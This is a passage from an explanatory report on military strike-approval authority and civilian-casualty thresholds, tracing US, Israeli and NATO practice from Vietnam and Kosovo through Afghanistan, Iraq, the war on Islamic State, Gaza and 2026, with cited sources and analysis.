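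The simplest way to keep a decision at a lower level is to delegate the authority in advance. If the defence secretary has already authorised the combatant commander to approve strikes above the cutoff, a 5 High target does not have to go to Washington. The estimate and the danger to the family are the same, but a general decides instead of a politician.

A strike can also be made in self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy. According to the Joint Staff, the force used should not exceed what is necessary to respond decisively to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If a group in a garage began firing rockets at a patrol, the commander on the spot could respond without asking a general.

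Troops taking fire from a site on the no-strike list may attack it without waiting for anyone to change its status. A force may also do so if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site for military purposes and there is a need to strike quickly. The defence secretary can withdraw this permission in the rules of engagement. The exception only removes the need to update the lists first, and the Joint Staff do not say that a fleeting target is also exempt from the casualty cutoff.

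They do say that the method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a lawful target. This conflicts somewhat with the cutoff, since referring a strike to Washington is bound to delay it. Possibly the rules of engagement impose the delay, and the estimate only shows that they apply. A commander about to lose a target might instead read the sentence as giving more freedom to strike without waiting.

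In NATO, time-sensitive targets still need approval. The council approves the matrix for them in advance, so staff do not have to work out who must approve while the target is moving. A component commander may also designate targets that are urgent for that component and approve attacks on them. NATO's targeting procedures do not cover close combat. For other attacks that are too immediate even for dynamic targeting, forces act directly under the rules of engagement and the law.

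The choice of weapon can have a similar effect, because the exemption for most direct-fire weapons may mean there is no figure to compare with the cutoff. Hitting the garage with a guided bomb could require the general's approval, while firing rockets at it from a helicopter might not trigger the same check.

The law of armed conflict applies to all of these routes. Belgium recorded a reservation to NATO's doctrine because a diagram in it seemed to place self-defence partly outside that law. Belgium holds that soldiers who fire back without seeking approval are still bound by the law.

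## How have approval levels changed since 2001?

The level of approval required for a strike has risen and fallen since 2001, sometimes more than once in the same war. Leaders who delegated approval to lower commanders usually said they needed faster decisions, while those who kept it at higher levels were worried about civilian deaths and their political consequences. Most of these approval levels were secret at the time, and the public learned of many from leaks, journalists and retired officers.

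| Date | Operation | Strikes covered | Who could approve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Afghanistan | All air strikes in the early stages | Commander of Central Command |
| March 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | More than 30 expected civilian deaths | Defence secretary |
| 2014 to autumn 2015 | War on Islamic State | Strikes with a higher risk to civilians | Commander of Central Command |
| From autumn 2015 | War on Islamic State | Up to 10 expected civilian casualties in some areas | Task force commander or deputy |
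| From December 2016 | War on Islamic State | Certain strikes, never publicly defined | Commanders below the task force commander |
| October 2023 | Gaza | Up to 20 civilians at risk | Mid-ranking Israeli officers |
| From November 2023 | Gaza | More than 10 civilians at risk, if the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat | Officers with special permission |

### Afghanistan and the missed chance to kill Mullah Omar

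When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, General Tommy Franks ran the war from Central Command's headquarters in Florida. He had to approve every bomb in the early stages, according to David Deptula, who directed the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The strict rules came from President George W. Bush. According to *Air Power Against Terror*, a RAND Corporation history of the campaign, Bush wanted to avoid any mistake that might suggest an indiscriminate war on Afghans or on Islam. Central Command also reused the approval procedures from its patrols over southern Iraq, a much slower operation. New sensors and communications had often cut the time between finding a target and being able to hit it to less than ten minutes, but requests for approval piled up at Central Command, and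 many targets got away.

On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a CIA Predator drone followed the convoy of Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, through Kandahar. In *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, Deptula says that Omar entered a building while fighter aircraft with 1,000-pound bombs waited two minutes away. The Predator fired at a vehicle outside instead, and Omar escaped.

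Other accounts differ. Peter Gersten, who headed the air force's Predator cell that night, told Defense Daily that a Central Command lawyer stopped the air commander, General Charles Wald, from attacking. The lawyer objected that nobody could prove the four people around Omar were bodyguards and not civilians. In Richard Whittle's account, which Strategic Study India (2014) reposted, Franks planned to decide himself whether to bomb the building. A week after the strike, Buncombe (2001) reported in *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'* that the CIA could have killed Omar but lacked permission.

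Some of these accounts may describe different moments of the same night. They agree that the air operations centre could not decide alone, but they do not establish who ordered the drone to fire, and The Intercept (2015) reported that nobody is exactly sure. Franks later complained that combat needs one line of authority, and that this operation had involved Central Command, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA. Deptula blames restrictive rules for Omar's escape, but confusion over who held the authority may have contributed as much.

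Gersten traces the casualty cutoff to that night. He says Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on numbers in advance, mainly so commanders could answer lawyers and others who questioned their decisions. If the limit was 6 casualties and the estimate was 4, a commander could go ahead. If Gersten is right, the cutoff began as a way to protect commanders' freedom to strike. His account is one officer's recollection two decades later, and he disliked the cutoff, but it fits how the rule works.

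### Were all of Rumsfeld's strikes approved?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, air commanders needed Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Gordon (2003), in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*, reported this after an internal briefing by General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air war. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them.

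Later accounts differ. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon analyst who worked on the targeting, says in Business Insider's *The Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians* that strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians had to go to either Rumsfeld or Bush for approval. In 2009 Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan, but he gave the threshold as 50 deaths, apparently confusing it with the number of strikes. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reports that the public record of the hearing shows the Pentagon's answer only as "(DELETED)".

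A separate investigation, Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), supports part of Moseley's account. A Central Command official told the organization that the command had listed 24 to 28 targets with high damage estimates and briefed them all the way up to Bush. American forces struck 20 of them. Planners had started with more than 11,000 aimpoints, and the official said that "many were thrown out, many were mitigated".

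The two counts may cover different things. Moseley counted proposed strikes, possibly including some that came up during the war, while the official described a list of targets. Both could be accurate, because planners may have dropped or redesigned the worst attacks before anyone asked Rumsfeld. A perfect approval rate therefore doesn't prove that he approved strikes carelessly. The official did not explain why forces didn't strike some of the listed targets, so there is no clear example of Rumsfeld or Bush refusing a strike.

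The rule also relied on someone making an estimate. A Pentagon source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command did not make adequate estimates for all of its hurried attacks on Iraqi leaders, because it thought there was no time. The United States launched 50 of these attacks. Without a sound estimate, the staff could not know whether a strike had crossed the threshold of 30.

The cutoff changed as the wars went on. A retired officer told Military Times that it was as high as 26 for some targets in Iraq during the surge of American troops that began in 2007, and was 9 in Afghanistan in 2010. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that the Afghan cutoff was at times as low as 1 because Washington feared a backlash. These figures are compatible because the cutoff depended on the target as well as the war. Gersten recalls a cutoff of 30 for Osama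 bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

### Delegation in the war on Islamic State

In the war on Islamic State, which began in 2014, senior leaders gradually delegated much of their authority over strikes with a high risk to civilians. *Air Power Against Terror* had predicted that they would keep that authority.

At first the cutoff was zero for most targets, and riskier strikes needed approval from Central Command. Soon after the bombing spread to Syria, commanders ruled out striking seven buildings that Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa because civilians were too close. Deptula says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target could take more than 45 days. He blames a demand for complete certainty that some strikes would cause no collateral damage.

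In the autumn of 2015, the Pentagon gave Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the task force fighting Islamic State, more authority to approve strikes. Officials told Military Times that fleeting targets could escape while commanders waited for approval from higher headquarters. They also said commanders could accept up to 10 civilian casualties in certain areas, which might be as small as a city block, and that this permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest missions still went to the White House for approval.

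The coalition confirmed in 2016 that MacFarland or his deputy could make decisions that had belonged to the head of Central Command. Its spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, called the change "incremental," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. A Pentagon spokesman added that delegation made the force "faster and more agile" and left its standards for protecting civilians unchanged.

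People inside the system understood the numbers differently. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the cutoff was only "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". An intelligence official recalled a soldier in the special operations drone programme saying, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." The soldier may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, the remark means that troops had permission to kill up to nine civilians, whether or not the target was worth it.

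Approval above the cutoff could be just as quick. By then Gersten was one of MacFarland's deputies, and he sometimes telephoned General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to ask for a limit of 15. He says Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". Gersten saw this as trust in a trained commander. It also means calling a higher level added little independent review in those urgent cases, although having to wake a four-star general may have discouraged weak requests.

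The next delegation came in December 2016, as Iraqi troops fought to retake Mosul. The Cipher Brief explains that Central Command allowed MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, to let his subordinates approve certain strikes. The coalition never publicly defined these strikes, but they probably carried a high risk to civilians. A coalition spokesman said that the change would give Iraqi forces quicker support, and that an Iraqi officer and a coalition officer still had to approve every strike.

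After a March 2017 bombing in Mosul killed more than 100 civilians, reporters asked whether the coalition had relaxed its rules. Townsend described "relatively minor adjustments" and said they had little to do with the reports of rising civilian casualties. A brigadier general in Erbil, two ranks below Townsend, had approved the strike.

The Cipher Brief's analysis defends the delegation as lawful because a junior commander must apply the same proportionality rule as a senior one. It also concedes a drawback, since the Pentagon's law of war manual says that senior commanders are likely to understand the wider campaign better and can draw on more resources to protect civilians. Townsend gave up some of that understanding and some of those resources for speed. He could withdraw the authority from a commander who used it badly, which gave some protection, but only in later strikes.

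### Why the Pentagon dropped the cutoff

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the casualty cutoff from its doctrine in a new, classified edition of the instruction on collateral damage estimation. The change attracted little attention. A spokesman later told Defense Daily, referring to such cutoffs, that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful". American staff therefore stopped using the 2015 edition's method of sorting targets into "5 Low" and "5 High". The current edition is also classified, so outsiders can't check whether a numerical cutoff has returned in some other form.

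Gersten objected that a fixed cutoff could not allow for the confusion and split-second timing of combat, and that it tried to quantify a moral judgement that commanders spend their careers learning to make. Deptula objected mainly to setting the cutoff at zero, which he argued went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco, who by then worked for a Dutch civilian protection group, thought the estimates were too unreliable for a limit to be much use. In 2003 his team had used old Iraqi census figures.

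Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, replied that the cutoff forced officials to discuss, before entering a war, how many civilian casualties they would accept. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, thought the cutoff made commanders consider people they would never meet. He might have worried less about losing the cutoff if the air force had checked its estimates against actual deaths.

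Removing the cutoff doesn't solve the serious problem Garlasco describes, because a commander who weighs expected deaths against military advantage still uses the same doubtful estimate. Without the cutoff, a high estimate no longer triggers a second opinion unless another order requires one. Garlasco said a broader programme of training, planning and investigation had replaced the cutoff. Those measures may protect civilians, but they do not determine who approves a strike. Deptula's complaint supports raising a limit of zero more than it supports having no limit.

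### Israel's order of October 2023

Israel also set numerical limits on the civilian deaths an officer could risk, and raised them sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in the New York Times in December 2024, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, the military issued an order that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The order covered the lowest-ranking fighters as well as commanders, so officers could attack a rank-and-file militant at home among his family.

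In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was in danger and feared a second invasion from Lebanon.

Strikes near a school or health facility still needed a senior commander's approval, which officers said commanders regularly gave. Four officers said that senior generals or political leaders occasionally approved attacks on Hamas leaders that put more than 100 civilians at risk. On 8 October, a further order capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day. Military officials called the cap a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, said that officers might have read it as a quota. The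 leadership removed the cap two days later.

Israel tightened some of the rules within weeks. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer.

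The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has disputed parts of this account. In its first reply, the IDF (2024) stressed the scale of the Hamas attack and said that its directives add restrictions to the law of war and never replace it. A month later, the IDF (2025) denied giving officers "sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike". It said that its thresholds determine which level of command decides, and that every commander must still judge whether each attack is proportionate. It also denied authorising any attack solely to kill one Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people.

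Neither reply denies that the threshold for mid-ranking officers was 20 or gives a different figure. The IDF is describing a rule about who may approve a strike, and on paper the order could have been one. It is harder to establish how officers used it. If they treated 19 expected deaths as acceptable because no one above them had to agree, the threshold would have worked as a permission. Either way, the order let a mid-ranking officer make decisions that had rarely been open to anyone in earlier wars in Gaza.

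### Strikes outside war zones

American presidents have kept separate rules for strikes on suspected terrorists in places such as Somalia and Yemen, which the government does not treat as areas of active fighting. These strikes are few and politically sensitive, so presidents have often helped choose the targets. The rules have shifted back and forth with the party in power.

| Rules | Who approved | Standard for civilians |
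|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Senior officials in Washington, with the president deciding some cases | Near certainty of no deaths or injuries |
| Trump, 2017 | Commanders, within plans for each country that the president had approved | Near certainty by default, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2022 | The president, for each person added to the list of targets | Near certainty of no deaths or injuries |
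| Trump, 2025 | Senior commanders | Not public |

Barack Obama announced the near-certainty standard in May 2013. The standard governs the outcome of a strike and is far stricter than the law of war. A leaked study described by CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* shows that strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 already needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president. The host government also had to agree, and one refusal stopped the operation.

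Obama did not apply the standard to strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The White House said it covered only action outside "areas of active hostilities" (Dilanian, 2014, *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria*). Adam Schiff, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said such restrictive rules would be very hard to follow in a large bombing campaign. Civilians in Yemen could therefore have stronger protection under American policy than those in Raqqa, although the same law of war applied to both.

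Donald Trump's 2017 rules removed the need for Washington to review each strike. They still required near certainty by default but allowed exceptions, and in some countries officials accepted only "reasonable certainty" that adult men would not be harmed. Joe Biden returned the decision to the White House. His rules exempted Iraq and Syria, and commanders could still approve strikes to defend American or partner forces in immediate danger. A senior defence official told CBS News that Biden's policies were carbon copies of those from Obama's second term.

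In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's new defence secretary, signed a directive that moved strike approval back down the chain of command. An official told Air Force Times that high-ranking officers could now order strikes without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025). Military leaders had complained that Biden's White House was too involved and that targets escaped while they waited for approval. A White House spokesman said the administration would not tolerate "Biden-era bureaucracy" (*Trump quietly rolls back restrictions on US airstrikes*, L'Orient Today).

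The senior defence official who spoke to CBS News said the change allowed commanders to damage terrorist groups faster and choose from more targets, but also raised the risk of bad decisions and accidental civilian deaths. Hegseth signed the directive at a meeting with Africa Command, and CBS News could not establish whether the other regional commands received the same one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* describes the change more broadly, as freeing American commanders from case-by-case approval in Washington.

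### The American rules in 2026

The loosening seems to have gone further since then. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. The article drew on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel and also covered the closing of the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Hegseth of deliberately weakening the safeguards that help forces comply with the law of war.

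These reports show the direction of change better than its extent, because they do not give a casualty threshold or the lowest rank that can now approve a strike. The orders for each theatre derive from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a general document that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signs. Just Security notes that it was last updated in 2005, so the important changes are probably in operation orders and directives that remain secret. As of late 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published either the 2025 directive or the approval levels for the war with Iran.

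Hegseth gave generals more freedom in Somalia but kept control of the new and disputed campaign against boats. Seven months after he signed the directive, he reserved approval of the first boat strikes for himself.

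## What happened when presidents and allied governments approved targets?

Political leaders approved individual targets long before Hegseth. President Lyndon Johnson did so for more than three years during the Vietnam War, and the American, British and French governments did so during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. Air commanders in both wars complained that politicians wasted aircraft and time. Defenders of political approval credit it with keeping China out of the Vietnam War and holding NATO together over Kosovo.

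### Rolling Thunder

Rolling Thunder was the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to late 1968. It began with more than 120 American and South Vietnamese aircraft attacking a small supply depot and a minor naval base, a start that Parks (1982) calls inauspicious.

In 1964 Pacific Command, the headquarters in Hawaii that ran the air war, drew up an eight-week campaign against 94 targets, including bridges, rail yards and docks (Rolling Thunder Remembered, *Operation Rolling Thunder*). President Johnson instead approved targets a few at a time. By mid-March 1965, Operation Rolling Thunder consisted of one mission a week in the southern part of North Vietnam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*.

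Pacific Command usually proposed targets to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington. The chiefs added their own recommendations and sent the proposals to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, agreed on what to recommend to President Johnson, who made the decision, often at his Tuesday lunch with a few advisers. For most of the campaign, no general regularly attended that lunch.

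Presidential approval could take months. A chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, lists three memos from the Joint Chiefs to McNamara between 19 February and 10 March 1966. McNamara wrote to Johnson in late March, and a White House lunch followed on 28 March. The chiefs particularly wanted to bomb the fuel depots around Hanoi and Haiphong, but American aircraft did not attack them until the end of June.

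Johnson's part in approving targets could be as small as ticking a box. In January 1967 Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, sent him a list of options for the next package of targets (Rostow, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*). Johnson ticked the line approving what Rusk and McNamara had recommended, and another line that changed "should" to "will". Bad weather then prevented attacks on six of the nine targets, and Washington had to authorise them again a month later.

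Johnson kept the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong off limits for long periods, along with a strip of land beside the Chinese border. He also barred strikes on the main fighter airfields until 1967, and he never allowed the navy to mine Haiphong harbour, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. He feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war, as China had in Korea in 1950 when American troops approached its border. His civilian advisers also wanted to be able to increase or reduce the bombing depending on how North Vietnam responded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

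Pilots had little choice over fixed targets, because Washington often set the target, the number of flights and the period for the attack. They had more freedom on armed reconnaissance, in which they searched permitted roads, railways and waterways and could attack the trucks, trains or boats they found. Their commanders kept asking for more freedom, and *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* records that Pacific Command renewed its campaign for a wider target list in January 1967.

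Kamps argues in *The JCS 94-Target List* that the original plan could have been effective and that politics prevented anyone from using it. The claim is hard to test because nobody flew the campaign, but there are reasons to doubt it. Until 1968 the war in the South was fought mostly by guerrillas, who needed few supplies from the North. The air chiefs expected that destroying vital industries would break North Vietnam's ability to fight, but the country had little industry. Faster approval would not have changed these conditions, nor would it have settled the disagreement among Johnson's advisers about what the bombing was for.

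### Nixon and Linebacker

Richard Nixon gave his commanders more freedom in 1972. After North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, he ordered Linebacker, a bombing campaign that ran from May to October. He had the navy mine Haiphong harbour. He also let commanders choose many targets and the timing of attacks without asking the White House each time, but he kept some limits, including restrictions near China. In December he ordered Linebacker II, eleven days of heavy bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong.

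These campaigns did more damage than Rolling Thunder, and air commanders have often cited them as proof that Johnson should have let the military choose the targets. But in 1972 the bombing was directed against an invading army with tanks, which needs far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do, so attacks on its supply lines hurt it more. Nixon had also visited Beijing that February and was improving relations with Moscow, which made intervention less likely. Johnson's fears in 1965 may therefore have been reasonable, even though China stayed out of the war in 1972. His limits may also have kept China from entering openly in the 1960s, but its staying out doesn't prove that they did.

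Crews did not necessarily get more choice when the White House exercised less control. In Linebacker II, Strategic Air Command planned the B-52 raids from its headquarters in Nebraska and at first sent the bombers in on similar routes night after night. North Vietnam shot down 15 of them.

### The Al Firdos bunker

In the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush left most targeting to his commanders. On 13 February, American F-117s bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a military command post. Hundreds of civilians were sheltering inside. Air Force Magazine's *30 Years After Desert Storm* puts the deaths at 200 to 400, while Wikipedia's *Amiriyah shelter bombing* gives at least 408.

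The White House insisted that day that the bunker was a command centre (Fitzwater 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Allied Bombing in Baghdad*). The Pentagon knew that Iraq had used it as a civilian shelter in the 1980s but thought its use had changed. Middle East Watch concluded in *The Bombing of Iraqi Cities* (1991) that the building was protected from attack unless the coalition first warned the civilians.

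After General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for a review of the bombing of Baghdad, senior commanders examined proposed targets in the city more closely, and attacks on its centre fell sharply. In *Baghdad*, Arkin says he thinks Powell misunderstood the campaign when he worried that it was becoming indiscriminate. Another review could have stopped the attack on the bunker only if the reviewer had had better information about who was inside.

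### How targets reached the capitals in 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of the province of Kosovo. Its leaders hoped that Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, would give in within days, but the war lasted 78 days. They had approved only 51 targets for the opening attacks, most of them air defences, and NATO aircraft attacked them all in three nights.

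Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, traces the approval chain for a fixed target:

1. Analysts at an American intelligence centre in England collected the latest satellite and drone pictures.
2. Planners in Belgium and Germany prepared a folder on the target, covering its military value and the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers checked it against the law of armed conflict.
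3. A coordination board reviewed the folder and sent it to Admiral James Ellis, the American task force commander in Naples.
4. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, examined the target personally.
5. If the target was sensitive, Washington, London and Paris could review it.
6. Staff in Germany chose the aim points and the bombs, while a ship in the Mediterranean did the same for cruise missiles.

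Britain, France and the United States claimed the right to review any target of high political significance, and any target in or near a civilian area if the risk of collateral damage was significant. France also reviewed targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics. Planners sorted targets into four tiers of sensitivity to collateral damage and could predict how far blast and broken glass would travel. Lambeth found that these predictions often persuaded political leaders to approve attacks in central Belgrade.

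By his account, the other 16 allies voted only on broad categories of target. But General Michael Short, the air commander, says in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Rome and Berlin also approved individual fixed targets. Each country's veto over the use of its own aircraft may explain part of the difference. Short sent out a list of the next day's targets and waited while allies consulted their capitals. He could give a target to another country if one refused in time, but had to cancel the strike if the refusal came after take-off. American bombers based in Britain also needed British approval.

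Short could approve attacks on tanks and other mobile targets himself, although he thought them a poor use of aircraft. On 14 April, American pilots looking for military vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo hit a convoy that included civilians on tractors. Serbian media reported 80 deaths. Short watched the video five times before he could see that the vehicles were tractors.

### What the capitals refused

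Clark sometimes telephoned Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, at the last minute to plead for one target by its number. Lambeth describes several targets that political leaders blocked or held up:

| Target | Objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and interior ministries in Belgrade | NATO's leaders called an attack premature on day 6 | Cruise missiles hit two interior ministry buildings later |
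| State television | NATO's leaders were still refusing in the third week | NATO attacked in the fifth week |
| Milosevic's villa at Dobanovci | NATO's political leaders hesitated | Approval took more than a month |
| Presidential palace | The Dutch government objected because it held a Rembrandt | The Dutch kept refusing |
| Occupied army barracks | Ambassadors feared killing too many conscripts | Ambassadors withheld approval |
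| Belgrade's electricity grid | President Jacques Chirac of France opposed lasting damage | NATO first used a weapon that caused short blackouts |

Soldiers in their barracks, including conscripts, are lawful targets, so the ambassadors were asking for more restraint than the law required. The objection to bombing the palace was about a Rembrandt and had little to do with civilian casualties. General Klaus Naumann, the chairman of NATO's military committee, complained that the painting wasn't even a good Rembrandt.

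Chirac agreed to a compromise on attacking the electricity grid, accepting a bomb that scattered carbon-graphite threads over power lines and short-circuited them. On 3 May it cut power to 70 percent of the country, but workers restarted the equipment within 15 hours, and they needed only four hours after a second attack. On 24 May NATO began three nights of heavier attacks that caused severe damage and left 80 percent of Serbia without power.

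Leaders also added restrictions after civilian deaths. Short recalls a daylight attack on a bridge near Nis on a market day, when about twenty civilians were on or near it. Afterwards NATO's leaders told him to bomb bridges only between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., and never on weekends, holidays or market days. He objected that Serbian gunners would soon know when to expect his aircraft, and thought the restrictions at least tripled the risk to crews.

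Human Rights Watch would have gone further. William Arkin, who led its study of the bomb damage, said that limits on daylight attacks could have reduced civilian deaths (Human Rights Watch (2000)). Short's fear for his crews was reasonable, but NATO lost only two aircraft to enemy fire during the war, and no airman died in combat.

### The Chinese embassy

On 7 May an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* reported that CIA officers had proposed the target and senior American and NATO planners had approved it. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* adds that President Bill Clinton approved the strike from a folder labelled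 "Belgrade Warehouse 1".

George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress two months later in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had the targeted agency's correct street address but needed coordinates. An officer estimated them from three maps, using a method that was designed for finding distant points on land and was too imprecise for bombing. The resulting coordinates were the embassy's, but none of the maps showed it there, because China had moved it in 1996.

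The CIA held three meetings on the target, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The folder carried no warning, so reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was right. They compared the coordinates with a database, but an analyst had based the building's entry on the same mistake. The check for nearby embassies failed because the databases still listed China's at its old address, four miles away. Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody consulted them.

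One intelligence officer nearly caught the mistake. He heard of the target by chance, remembered that the arms agency was a block away, and called the task force in Naples on 4 May. He then left for a training course. When he returned on 7 May, he found the target on that night's list and called again, but the bomber was already on its way. The staff in Europe understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the agency.

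John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, admitted that senior approvers did not normally question a target's location (Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). They asked about its military value, the likely damage and whether a different time or direction of attack would spare civilians. These questions were sensible, but the building was the wrong one, and none of the further approvals included an independent check of its address. Hamre said that this was the only such error among more than 900 targets.

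China rejected the American explanation. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* recounts an allegation by unnamed NATO sources that the United States bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav army signals. The New York Times investigated and found no evidence of a deliberate attack, and the known errors are enough to explain the bombing.

Clark's demand for more targets probably contributed. He wanted 2,000 candidates once the original list ran out, and Lambeth argues that this pressure led the CIA to propose a target on its own for the first time.

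### Did political approval waste force and time?

The early figures support Short's complaint. NATO took 12 days to fly as many strike missions as the coalition against Iraq had flown in the first 12 hours of the 1991 air campaign. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of strikes on fixed targets were against targets already hit, and crews joked about "bouncing rubble". Lambeth mainly blames the shortage of approved targets and the slow approval process, along with Clark's wish to keep bombing anyway. Sharing targets with allies also weakened security, because at least one of them leaked information to Yugoslavia, according to Clark.

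Bad weather and disagreements between the generals also contributed to the delay. On 20 of the first 35 days, weather stopped or spoiled more than half of the planned bombing flights. In his memoir *Waging Modern War*, which Lambeth quotes, Clark calls Serbian ground troops in Kosovo his top priority. Short wanted to attack power stations and ministries in Belgrade. When Short described a police headquarters there as the "jewel in the crown", Clark disagreed and made clear that his own priorities took precedence.

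Clark reviewed targets as closely as any politician. In daily video conferences he asked whether a building was an apartment block, or whether planners could move an aim point by 100 feet. Short wanted leaders to approve whole categories of target, list any exceptions and leave the rest to him. That might have saved time in the capitals, but he and Clark would still have disagreed.

It is also uncertain whether heavier bombing at the start would have ended the war sooner. Milosevic gave in on 3 June, ten days after the severe attacks on the power grid began. During the same period, a UN tribunal indicted him, Russia stopped backing him and NATO moved closer to a ground invasion. William Cohen, the defence secretary, and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that nobody could be certain why he gave in (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The NATO Way of War*).

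### Did it hold the alliance together?

Cohen and Shelton told the Senate that the United States could not have fought the war without its allies' bases, transit rights and political support. If so, an ally's objection deserved weight even when its own aircraft did little of the bombing. The alliance held together. At a summit in Washington in late April, its leaders agreed that they had to win, and they became more willing to attack major infrastructure. Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016) concludes that even the embassy bombing did not seriously threaten the war effort.

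The attack on the power grid is the best evidence that political review helped. Chirac would not accept high explosives at first, and the graphite bomb let NATO attack the grid without overruling him. But Serbian atrocities, shown daily on television, also pushed the allies together. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, thought NATO should have reached the April consensus before it started bombing. If he was right, some of the target-by-target review was a substitute for an agreement on the whole war that governments had never reached.

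The claim that political approval limited escalation is harder to support. Russia stayed out of the fighting and helped negotiate an end to it, but nobody knows whether it would have acted differently if NATO had bombed Belgrade harder in March. The worst crisis with another major power came from a strike on a target that had passed every review. Political leaders then halted the bombing of Belgrade for two weeks.

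Political review also failed to keep doubtful targets off the list. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents and attributed more than half of them to attacks on illegitimate or questionable targets. These targets included bridges, heating plants and the state television headquarters, which NATO bombed on 23 April after weeks of political hesitation. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, written for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), estimates that the attack on the headquarters killed 10 to 17 people.

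Human Rights Watch concluded that NATO had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed war crimes. The tribunal's committee advised against a criminal investigation, and the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the advice, Amnesty International (2000) reported. The committee reasoned that in every case either the law was too unclear or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence. It had not interviewed anyone who directed or carried out the bombing, according to CBS News (2000), so its advice is weak evidence of how carefully the governments chose their targets.

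## What power do military lawyers have over a strike?

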